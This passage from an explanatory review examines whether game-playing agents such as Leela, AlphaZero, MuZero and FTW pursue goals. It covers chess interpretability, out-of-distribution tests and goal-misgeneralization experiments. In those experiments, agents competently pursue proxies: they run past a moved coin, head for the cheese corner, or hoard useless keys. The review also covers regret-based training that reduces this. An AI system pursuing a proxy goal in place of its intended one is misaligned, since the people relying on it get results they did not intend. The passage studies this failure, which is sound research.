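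In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves, with the opponent's replies in between. The network represented those moves too, but more weakly the further ahead they were. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal winning lines, interfering with one line tended to make the network favor the other, as expected if it compared them. Cruz also found that one attention head mattered mainly in positions that lead to checkmate and another mainly in positions that don't.

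This evidence is ambiguous. The network's first move depends on where its own later moves would lead, which is closer to planning than the bundle-of-habits description allows. But the network also has specialized parts for different kinds of position, as a large collection of learned patterns would, and Cruz says that the tests cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner and colleagues note that they studied only positions chosen as likely to require look-ahead.

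Search also played a part in producing this ability. Leela's network learned by imitating the search results of an earlier model, and those results reflected the consequences of moves several turns ahead. Training therefore favored some look-ahead within the network, because a network that can look ahead can imitate a search more easily.

### Forgotten puzzles

Leela's network sometimes represents the winning move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The early layers' choices were crude, such as grabbing the nearest piece, and the network's estimated rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 2,268 after the last. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move as its first choice but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues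 call these forgotten puzzles.

They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network missed the first move of the winning line but found every later move once the first was played for it. Their other filters were nearly the same as those of Jenner and colleagues, who had kept only puzzles that the network solves. In 87.3 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent, the network chose a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, over the winning one. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

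The internal look-ahead was still working. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, they found that the network's state contained the later moves of the winning line, and that interfering with this information lowered the correct move's remaining probability. In one forgotten mate in two, the final output gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent. Setting the single number in the attention head to zero reduced this to 1.0 percent.

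To find out what overrode the winning move, they measured how strongly each layer favored features such as king safety. For every legal move *m*, they used an older version of Stockfish to calculate how much the move changes a feature, and weighted that change by the probability that layer ℓ gives the move:

Δ*c*(ℓ) = Σ π(ℓ, *m*) · Δ*c*(*m*)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 30 percent and the quiet move 70 percent scores 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 10 = −5. A later layer that gives them 5 and 95 percent scores +7.5, so it favors safety more than the earlier layer does. Across real positions, the early and middle layers favored attack, and the late layers increasingly favored safe play.

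Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations to weaken that preference. The best adjustment made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions had far less effect. Caution is therefore a cause of the failures, but the 129 new failures show that it helps on other puzzles. The causal tests cover one network, although forgotten puzzles also appeared in other Leela networks.

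Leela's network has a second output that estimates the value of a position, as AlphaZero's does. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this value was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. These values come from running the network again on the position after each move. When the network chooses a move, it runs once on the current position, and nothing in that run compares the values of the positions that could follow. The higher values therefore don't show that the network identified the better move and then chose another.

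Search makes that comparison. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 percent of its simulations went to the winning move, which was the most tried move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. So if these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. They probably never did, and the network applied a cautious pattern that is usually right. In matches, the full engine also finds the winning move given enough simulations, though it takes longer because the network gives that move a low prior, as in the worked example.

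For the network alone, this is some of the best evidence for the habit view. A general tendency toward safe play overrides a win that other parts of the network have already found, mostly in positions that call for a sacrifice. The network finds sacrifices in many other puzzles, so this tendency isn't a competing goal of staying safe. The network is better described as pursuing a win imperfectly. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it doesn't make full use of its capabilities.

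Leela's combination of network and search is considerably more consistent than its network alone. The network evaluates positions well and identifies promising moves, and the search keeps a move from being rejected only because the network gave it a low prior. If AlphaZero's network has similar gaps, which is likely but untested here, some of the persistence that people saw in its matches was a property of the whole system and not of the network.

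### Which part of the consistency needs search

In chess, shogi and Go, search during play appears to be necessary for the most impressive part of the consistency, finding a win that requires a move that usually loses. The 1,000 Elo gap, the Go result of Hamrick and colleagues and the forgotten puzzles all support this. Ordinary purposeful play depends much less on search. Without it, Leela's network is still a strong player, and MuZero's network did most of what the full agent could do on most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tested.

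Even so, a network that plays well without search may have learned to do so from search during training. AlphaZero's network learns its move probabilities only from search results, so there is no version trained without search to compare it with. MuZero's ablations come closer to that comparison, and a version trained with only one step of look-ahead reached less than half of the full version's score. The view that AlphaZero's goal comes from its search could therefore still be right about how the network learned to play consistently, even if the trained network keeps most of that consistency without search.

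Search can't explain consistent play in general, because FTW used no look-ahead search in play or in training. Its network design mattered, but even the version without the two-timescale memory captured flags on maps it had never seen. FTW may have learned some internal look-ahead, as Leela did, but the tests of its internal state don't show whether FTW did.

Three different designs therefore produced agents that kept pursuing an outcome across many situations: a search with exact rules, a search with a learned model, and a network that reacts directly to what it sees. So probably none of these designs is necessary for consistency. Each agent may have become consistent for its own reasons, and FTW's consistency had clearer limits than AlphaZero's. If all three share a cause, a natural candidate is the variety of situations in training. This fits the board games and Capture the Flag, where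 opponents, positions or maps kept changing. It fits MuZero's Atari games less well, because each of them started in almost the same way every time.

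## How chess networks handle positions they rarely met in training

If variety in training made these agents consistent, they should play worse in the kinds of positions they rarely met in training. Chess allows fairly direct tests. People have composed positions that confuse chess programs, and researchers can change the starting position, or even how one side wins, without changing how the pieces move.

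### What self-play leaves out

AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess all began from the same position, in which each side has 20 legal moves. Even if that number stayed at 20, the first three moves by each side could be played in 20⁶, or 64 million, ways, which is more than AlphaZero could have tried in its training games.

A network can manage without seeing every position. The gap is more serious when the program's own choices avoid certain kinds of position, as AlphaZero's did in its shogi openings. The version of AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues trained chose the first 30 moves of a game partly at random, and after that always played the move its search had tried most. If a position arises only after a blunder on move 40, AlphaZero would meet it mainly early in training, while it still made such blunders, and the later, stronger networks would learn little about it. That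 is fine for a program that only has to play well from the opening, but people also ask chess engines about positions that good play would never reach.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, lists the very high number of training games among the things that improve coverage. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), Trudeau and Bowling measured coverage in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go for standard AlphaZero and for Go-Exploit, a version that begins many training games from positions stored during earlier play. Standard AlphaZero met more distinct positions early in the game, but fewer later on and fewer in total. Its value estimates were also worse. In 9 by 9 Go games played from the opening, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on, the average squared error between estimate and result was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between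 0.214 and 0.241 for the four variants of Go-Exploit.

Variety may not fully explain the improvement. Games that begin halfway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step, and each finished game gives the network a separate result to learn from.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that training on more games from the opening can stop improving a program. They continued training a program that already played 9 by 9 Go well, starting its games from the empty board, from stored positions picked at random, or from positions it had misjudged. They measured misjudgment by averaging the squared gap between the program's estimate and the result from that position to the end of the game. If the estimate stayed at 0.8 and the program then lost, which counts as −1, the average would be (0.8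 − (−1))² = 3.24.

Training from the misjudged positions raised the win rate against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, from 69.3 to 78.2 percent, while more games and random variety did not help. Self-play had therefore left gaps that the same kind of program could fill by training from those positions.

### Positions composed to fool chess programs

Zahavy and colleagues collected two sets of chess positions that they thought AlphaZero was unlikely to have seen in self-play. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row. In one, taken from a 1970 game, Black was losing and offered his queen. White took it, Black closed the position, and White could not break through. White would have won by leaving the queen alone and fighting for a pawn on the edge of the board. Many chess engines also take the queen.

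The Penrose set contains 53 positions and is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed one of them as a way to study how human thinking differs from a computer's. In that position, White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The pawns shut Black's queen and rooks into a corner, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Most of the set consists of similar blocked positions and fortresses, in which one side can't make progress however much extra material it has.

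Scoring on the Penrose set compares the program's value estimate after its search with the true result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It accepts an error of up to 0.25, so any estimate from 0.25 to 0.75 is correct for a drawn position. The move that the program chooses does not affect the score.

With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 11.76 percent of the Challenge set and 3.64 percent of the Penrose set. Zahavy and colleagues looked at what its network and search produced in several positions:

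| Position | Correct result | Network's move preferences | Network's value estimate | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose variation with two legal moves | Draw by either move | About equal | Win for White | Draw |
| Original Penrose position | Draw if the king stays on light squares | About equal for right and wrong moves | Win | Loss |
| Challenge puzzle, first move | Draw by a knight capture | Favors the capture | Draw for the capture, win for the other moves | Loss for every move |
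| Same puzzle, later move | Draw by one king move | Low for every legal move | Win for every move | Wrong move chosen |

Search corrected the estimate in the first of these positions. In the first step of the Challenge puzzle, search made matters worse, because the network already preferred the right move and valued it correctly.

These look like capability failures. In the position with two legal moves, White has only a king and five pawns against a knight, three bishops and five pawns. If AlphaZero had learned to pursue material, its network should have predicted a loss for White, but it predicted a win. The network's estimates seem not very informative in such positions, and AlphaZero's choices don't advance any other outcome it could have been pursuing competently.

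The queen offer is harder to interpret because taking the queen gains the most material but gives up the win. A program that takes it might be pursuing material, or it might not foresee that the position will close. Zahavy and colleagues publish solve rates for whole sets, so we don't know which move AlphaZero chose. However, the result for Stockfish 8 makes the second explanation plausible for engines in general. Its programmers wrote the goal of checkmate into its search, yet with 20 minutes per position it solved only 32 percent of the Penrose set. Failing on fortresses is therefore poor evidence that a program has a goal other than checkmate.

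Specially trained opponents can reveal such gaps, as composed positions do. Opponents trained to exploit superhuman Go programs have beaten them, so strong results against ordinary opponents don't show that a program plays well against every opponent.

### Training from the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that AlphaZero failed because it had never met similar positions. To test this, they trained a version that began half of its self-play games from the usual starting position and half from a random position in the two puzzle sets. It received no solutions and learned from the results of its own games. They then extended the puzzle training in three steps, each added to the one before.

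| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of the games start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also from later positions in the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also more random choice of moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also with the draw counter already advanced | 94.11% | 100% |

AlphaZero's input includes a counter for the fifty-move rule. It rises with each move by either side, and the game is drawn when it reaches 100. A fortress that starts with the counter at 0 may take a hundred moves to end in a draw. If the counter starts at 80, the draw is only 20 moves away, so the program can detect sooner that neither side can make progress.

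The second row changes almost nothing but the training distribution. The reward, the algorithm and the network stayed the same, so nothing in AlphaZero's design prevented it from evaluating these positions correctly. But games started from puzzles were probably shorter, as in Go-Exploit, which would have given the network more results to learn from. The lower rows also changed how the program explored. The training added only 68 puzzle positions, so the added variety was narrow.

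Every row in the table shows the program's results on the same puzzles it trained from, which is the most important limitation. Zahavy and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with the Penrose set. In one, they randomly picked 36 positions for training and kept 17 for testing. The program solved 88.24 percent of the 17. Many of the test positions were variations on training positions, with a bishop or pawn added or removed.

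The 88 percent is only slightly above the 87 percent that a program would score by calling every position a draw, because 46 of the 53 positions in the set are draws. The scores of 96 and 100 percent are higher, but they are for positions from training.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained the program on the whole set except the original Penrose position and its 16 variations. It solved 2 of those 17 positions (11.76 percent). Since 15 of the 17 are draws, it had evidently not learned to call everything a draw. But it also hadn't learned a general idea of a fortress from the 36 other positions, which included the second Penrose position with its variations and many blocked positions. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) describes a similar limit in a much smaller game. AlphaZero trained with a blocked square in one place failed when the block moved, even with 1,000 simulations. Training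 with the block in two or three places fixed this.

The baseline also differs elsewhere in the same study, and the difference is unexplained. There, standard AlphaZero with the same small-scale training and a million simulations solves 41 percent of the Penrose set and 29 percent of the Challenge set. Compared with those figures, training from the puzzles still brought a large gain, though a much smaller one than from 4 to 96 percent. The failure on the missing family, which matters most for breadth, does not depend on the baseline.

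These results suggest that AlphaZero's network and search can handle fortresses, but that this ability depends on having trained on closely related ones. The experiment can't show whether training changed any goal the program had, because every version was rewarded for the result of the game. A program that always pursued winning would improve in the same way once it could evaluate the positions.

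### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to broaden training without showing the program any puzzles. They trained ten players who share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player. Player 0 gets the ordinary reward. Each of the others gets a mixture,

*r* = (1 − λ) *r*(difference) + λ *r*(result)

where λ sets how much the result of the game counts. The difference reward depends on where a player's pieces stand on average over its games, compared with those of the most similar teammate. If the distance between the two is *d* and the target distance is *D*, the reward is multiplied by 1 − (*d*/*D*)³. At half the target distance the factor is 0.875, so moving further apart pays. At the target it is 0. Beyond the target it is negative, so the players have no reason to become so unusual that they play badly.

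The players developed different styles, such as castling at different times and choosing different moves in well-known openings. To solve a puzzle as a team, the players each run their own search. A fixed rule then uses the search results to pick one player's answer, without access to the solution. The table gives solve rates for the larger training runs, with 100 million simulations per position. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, but in practice, always picking the right player's answer would require knowing the solutions.

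| Puzzle set | Standard AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's chosen answer | Any player correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |

Ten players get ten chances at each puzzle, which would raise the last column even if they were all alike. To test for this effect, Zahavy and colleagues let the strongest player search repeatedly with different random choices. On the Lichess puzzles, the diverse team still solved more than that player did.

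Player 0 offers the closest comparison for the effect of more varied training games. Like standard AlphaZero, it is rewarded only for results and essentially plays against itself, but it shares a network that has also learned from nine other players' games. In matches from 74 openings chosen to favor one side, it scored 54.25 percent against standard AlphaZero, an advantage of about 30 Elo. Choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the team's advantage to about 50 Elo. The whole team trained on the same number of games as standard AlphaZero, so extra training does not explain the gain. The benefit was uneven on the puzzles. In smaller training runs, player 0 solved 16 percent of the Challenge set against 29 percent for standard AlphaZero, but the set has only 15 puzzles, so a difference of one or two can easily be luck.

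All ten players scored above 53 percent in the matches, although nine of them had a second reward unrelated to winning. A program can evidently learn to play in a particular style and still pursue wins, so the mobile style people noticed in AlphaZero's games doesn't mean that mobility was its goal. Despite its variety, the team missed nearly half of the Penrose set, even when a correct answer from any player counted.

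### A network that learned by imitation

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a network on many more kinds of unnatural position. The network, a transformer with about 270 million parameters, learned from roughly 525 million positions from Lichess games. Stockfish had scored every legal move in each position, and the network was trained to predict the best one. It takes the current position as text and outputs a move. It does not search, and it is not restricted to legal moves.

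Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions from the training data that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as boards with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same color, so they could be sure the network had never seen one. They also tested it on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The most extreme test gave White 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

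| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

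In the puzzles with unusual pieces, the network made only four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. It rarely made this mistake, even though 342 of the puzzles contained such a piece. The network must therefore have learned how pieces move in a form that applies to unfamiliar boards.

The low agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret. A starting position has many reasonable first moves, and two strong players may choose different ones. With ten knights and three rooks against a king, a great many moves probably still lead to checkmate, so a network could disagree with Stockfish nearly every time and still win. The 2 percent agreement means that the network rarely chose Stockfish's preferred move. We would need to see it fail to win when the games are played out before calling this a capability failure.

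Mészáros and colleagues played out complete games of ordinary chess and Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61 percent in ordinary chess and 36 percent in Chess960. Its choice of first moves may help explain the gap. From the 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced its queen's pawn or the neighboring c-pawn two squares 72 percent of the time, while Stockfish did so 28 percent of the time. These are common first moves in ordinary chess, and the network seems to prefer them even when the pieces behind the pawns are arranged differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 matches, and the network still scored lower than in ordinary chess.

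This is a partial capability failure. Chess960 has the same goal as ordinary chess, and the network kept making sensible moves toward it, but less effectively. On Lichess, where it played people and programs, the network was rated 1,571 in Chess960 and 1,550 in fast games of ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players can't use their memorized openings in Chess960 either, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

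### Horde, where one side wins differently

The chess variant Horde changes how Black wins. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the ordinary pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

The variant can therefore help distinguish a program that pursues winning from one that repeats familiar patterns. White has its usual goal but a very strange position. Black's pieces start in a familiar position, but attacks that normally end in checkmate can no longer do so because White has no king. A program that has the new rule and pursues winning should abandon those attacks and concentrate on captures. The network of Mészáros and colleagues did not have the new rule, since its input describes only the board. The input showed that White had no king, but the network had no way to learn how that affected the result.

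The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time in Horde, but finished last in a tournament with five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports the variant. It won 31 of 250 games as White. The study's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table implies 45 as Black and 76 in total, which matches the reported score of 15 percent over 500 games.

Mészáros and colleagues interpret the network's better result as Black as a sign that it had adapted to the new objective by learning that captures are good. But Black won about 58 percent of all games in the tournament, so Black's side was easier for every player, and the network's 45 wins against 31 are in nearly the same proportion. The network also could not learn during the matches, because its training had ended. If it captured pawns readily, that was because captures are usually good in ordinary chess.

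Its losses as White are best described as capability failures, because White's goal had not changed and the network played badly with an army of pawns. Its play as Black could be goal misgeneralization if it competently pursued material for its own sake, but Horde can't show this. Black wins by capturing everything White has, so pursuing material and pursuing victory call for much the same moves. A variant such as antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces, would separate the two more clearly. If the network, not knowing the new rule, skillfully kept its pieces and captured its opponent's, it would be competently pursuing the wrong outcome.

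These results are also limited evidence about AlphaZero because the transformer learned by imitation. Its training rewarded agreement with Stockfish and did not use the result of the game. If the network pursued winning at all, it learned to do so by copying an engine that did. Its training positions came from games between people, who blunder into lopsided positions that a strong program playing itself would avoid, so in that respect they were more varied than AlphaZero's. The transformer also had no search to correct its first choice.

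If AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of Horde, its search could find nearby wins, but its value estimates would still be suited to ordinary chess, much as they would be in chess with the checkmate rule reversed. Comparing its moves early and late in the game would show how much of its pursuit of winning came from the rules in its search and how much from its training.

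## Experiments that changed how varied the training was

The chess results show that a network handles positions well when it has trained on similar ones. According to the breadth view, variety in training is also what made the agents pursue a goal. Habits tied to one setting stop earning reward when the setting keeps changing, as a memorized route to a piece of cheese does when every game takes place in a new maze. An agent that pursues a stand-in for the goal, such as the corner where the cheese usually is, will also eventually lose reward, because the cheese will not always be there. On the strongest version of the view, if training is varied enough, only policies that track the goal survive it.

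FTW's designers never compared narrow training with broad training, but other researchers have done so in simpler games. Their results support the argument about memorized routes, but the argument about stand-ins holds only under a condition that many varied training distributions don't meet.

### MuZero on new levels

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, 16 video games whose levels come from a randomized program. For each game, they trained agents for 30 million frames on 10, 100, 500 or an unlimited number of levels, then tested them on new levels. The scores below are averages over the 16 games, on a scale where 0 and 1 are a reference minimum and maximum score for each game. The last column is for a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct the screen image from its internal state.

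| Training levels | MuZero on its training levels | MuZero on new levels | With image reconstruction, on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

MuZero did equally well on its training levels however many there were. When it trained on only 10 levels, almost nothing it learned helped on other levels, but with enough training levels it learned to play the game in general. The figures for 10 and 100 levels come from a single training run each, but the trend is large enough that this doesn't matter much.

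Image reconstruction is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict parts of its own data as well as rewards. It hardly helped with 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100, so the extra training signal was useful only when there was enough variety to learn from.

Anand and colleagues also measured the effect of planning by comparing MuZero with a Q-learning agent that used the same code and network but did not search. After training on 500 levels, the Q-learning agent scored 0.36 on new ones. Training it to predict several steps ahead, as MuZero does, raised this to 0.45, and the full MuZero scored 0.50. Search helped, but much less than going from 10 training levels to an unlimited supply. This comparison is loose because that change is far bigger than anyone designing a real system would consider.

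The benefits were weaker in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on varied goal positions within a task, MuZero succeeded every time when only the goal position was new. When the whole task was new, it succeeded in 26.5 percent of attempts after training on 10 tasks and 17.7 percent after training on 45, compared with 97.6 and 77.2 percent on the training tasks. The Q-learning agent succeeded in 6.8 and 10.8 percent of attempts on new tasks, and image reconstruction made little difference. A new Procgen level moves the walls and enemies, but a new Meta-World task changes what earns reward, and the agent first has to find out what that is.

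These scores measure competence and don't identify the goal behind it. In the ordinary version of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end would therefore get the same score on every level, old or new.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level by moving the coin. A CoinRun agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always next to the right-hand wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

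The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, because their skill carried over but their apparent goal was the wrong one. Consistent with the breadth view, training on 100,000 levels discouraged memorizing routes, since no fixed sequence of jumps would have worked on all of them. But it did nothing to discourage running to the right, which had led to the coin every time.

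Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with a memory and nearly 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. Their agent still learned the same wrong goal. It earned almost as much reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably been collecting coins only when they happened to lie in its path.

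A small amount of the right kind of variety did help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents for which the coin had a random position in some share of the training levels:

- With no such levels, the agents usually missed the coin, though somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have.
- With 2 percent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, they missed it far less often.
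- With larger shares, they missed it less often still.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one in training. This modest variation was enough to make the coin a better guide to reward than the end of the level.

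### Other stand-ins

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The cheese was away from the exact corner in many of these training levels, but going toward the corner was still a good way to get near it, so relying on location did little harm.

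In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the test, it went for the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape had always appeared together in training, so the reward could not have taught the agent to prefer one over the other. The preference must have come from something else, such as which feature was easier for the network to learn.

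In a third environment, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had become a proxy for reward, much as material can in chess. The agent sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display, which looks more like a capability failure.

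The CoinRun agent had two parts that could have held a goal, a policy and a value estimate, and they favored different things. The value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to it. To test whether the policy also favored the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. If the policy had agreed with the value estimate, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. AlphaZero's search uses the value estimate before every move, but FTW, like the CoinRun agent, acted directly from its policy, so FTW's value estimate is an unreliable guide to what it pursued.

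Running right every time could also be called a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference, which compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment:

*p*(agent)(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)  and  *p*(device)(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

The first sum runs over possible goals *R*, and the second runs over devices *d*, which are simple rules for reacting to the immediate situation. The weights η give how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. If the goals make the path more likely than the devices do, but the path earns little reward, the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization.

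The researchers tested the method on scripted paths in a small grid. For paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, it gave 0.07. The method works when the grid is small and the list of possible goals is short. The researchers say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and it does not naturally fit games with several agents, so it could not be applied directly to FTW.

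### Apples, shields and monsters

The length of the training games can also determine which goal an agent learns. Shah and colleagues built a grid in which collecting an apple gives a reward of +1 and colliding with a monster gives −1. The agent can also pick up shields, which give no reward, but if a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

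Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes hardly ever met a grid without them. Later in the test, when the monsters had often disappeared, this agent kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200. After the monsters were gone, both collected shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

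The agent with short episodes had enough information to learn the intended goal, because in training it ate some apples and got reward for them, and it never got reward for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in 25 steps, so the reward gave it little incentive to change that preference. The agent collected somewhat fewer shields than one that always preferred them would have, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and the proxy.

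The test of FTW without opponents resembles the grid without monsters, since both removed a threat that had been present throughout training. But FTW kept capturing flags, which had always earned reward directly, while the other agent kept collecting shields, which had only been useful against monsters. The two cases would have been alike if FTW had spent the match guarding its base.

### How little a rare exception costs

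Simple arithmetic shows why a proxy can survive in varied training. Suppose that 2 levels in 100 separate the coin from the end of the level. An agent that pursues the coin earns 1 on every level. An agent that runs to the end earns 1 on the 98 ordinary levels and, because it sometimes hits the coin by accident, an average of 0.3 on the other two. Its average reward is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.986

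so pursuing the wrong goal costs it only 0.014. In general, if a share α of the levels are proxy-distinguishing and the proxy earns *r* on those, the loss is α(1 − *r*).

| Share of levels that separate coin and end | Average reward, coin agent | Average reward, level-end agent | Loss from the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

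The loss does not depend on the total number of levels. If the share of distinguishing levels is 0 percent, the loss is 0 whether there are a hundred levels or a hundred million, which fits the two CoinRun studies. The formula also fits the maze in which the cheese could be anywhere near the corner. The share was high there, but so was *r*, because an agent that headed for the corner often came close to the cheese.

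Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version. Because training never finds the perfect policy, they assume it stops at one whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, at least one policy that meets this condition pursues the proxy perfectly on every level. With ε at 0.02, training could stop at the level-end agent in the example.

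The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. An average loss of 0.014 is small, but a learning algorithm adjusts the network after particular levels, and the loss is 0.7 on the levels that distinguish the goals. That may be why including 2 percent of such levels made so much difference in CoinRun. Experiments are needed to find how large the share has to be in a particular game.

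### Choosing the levels where the agent falls short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such experiments in three small maze environments modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues. A mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, or for cheese that usually lies on a dish, or it collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent and compared two ways of choosing what to train on. Random sampling simply draws levels in those proportions. The alternative favors levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the best score that any policy could get on a level θ and the score of the agent's policy π:

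*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

In the coin example, the level-end agent's regret is 0 on 98 levels and 0.7 on the other two. A trainer that picks the levels with the highest regret would present only those two, raising the agent's average regret from 0.014 to 0.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels, so pursuing a wrong goal can lower its reward on those levels by at most ε.

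Real training can only approximate this. One method keeps a store of 4,096 levels, replaces those with low regret, and trains on the rest. Another, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. Both methods require the best possible score on each level. The researchers either estimated it from the highest score the agent had achieved there or computed it exactly, which is practical only in simple mazes.

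| Environment | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random sampling | With regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | 1% for every method, lower for some |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Below 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depends on the regret estimate |

With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than random sampling in the keys environment. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance on levels where chests were scarce, so its highest score was a poor estimate of the best possible score, and ACCEL stored the wrong levels. Low scores elsewhere were mostly due to proxies rather than incompetence, since agents that scored poorly on distinguishing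 levels still did well on ordinary ones and were good at reaching the corner or the dish.

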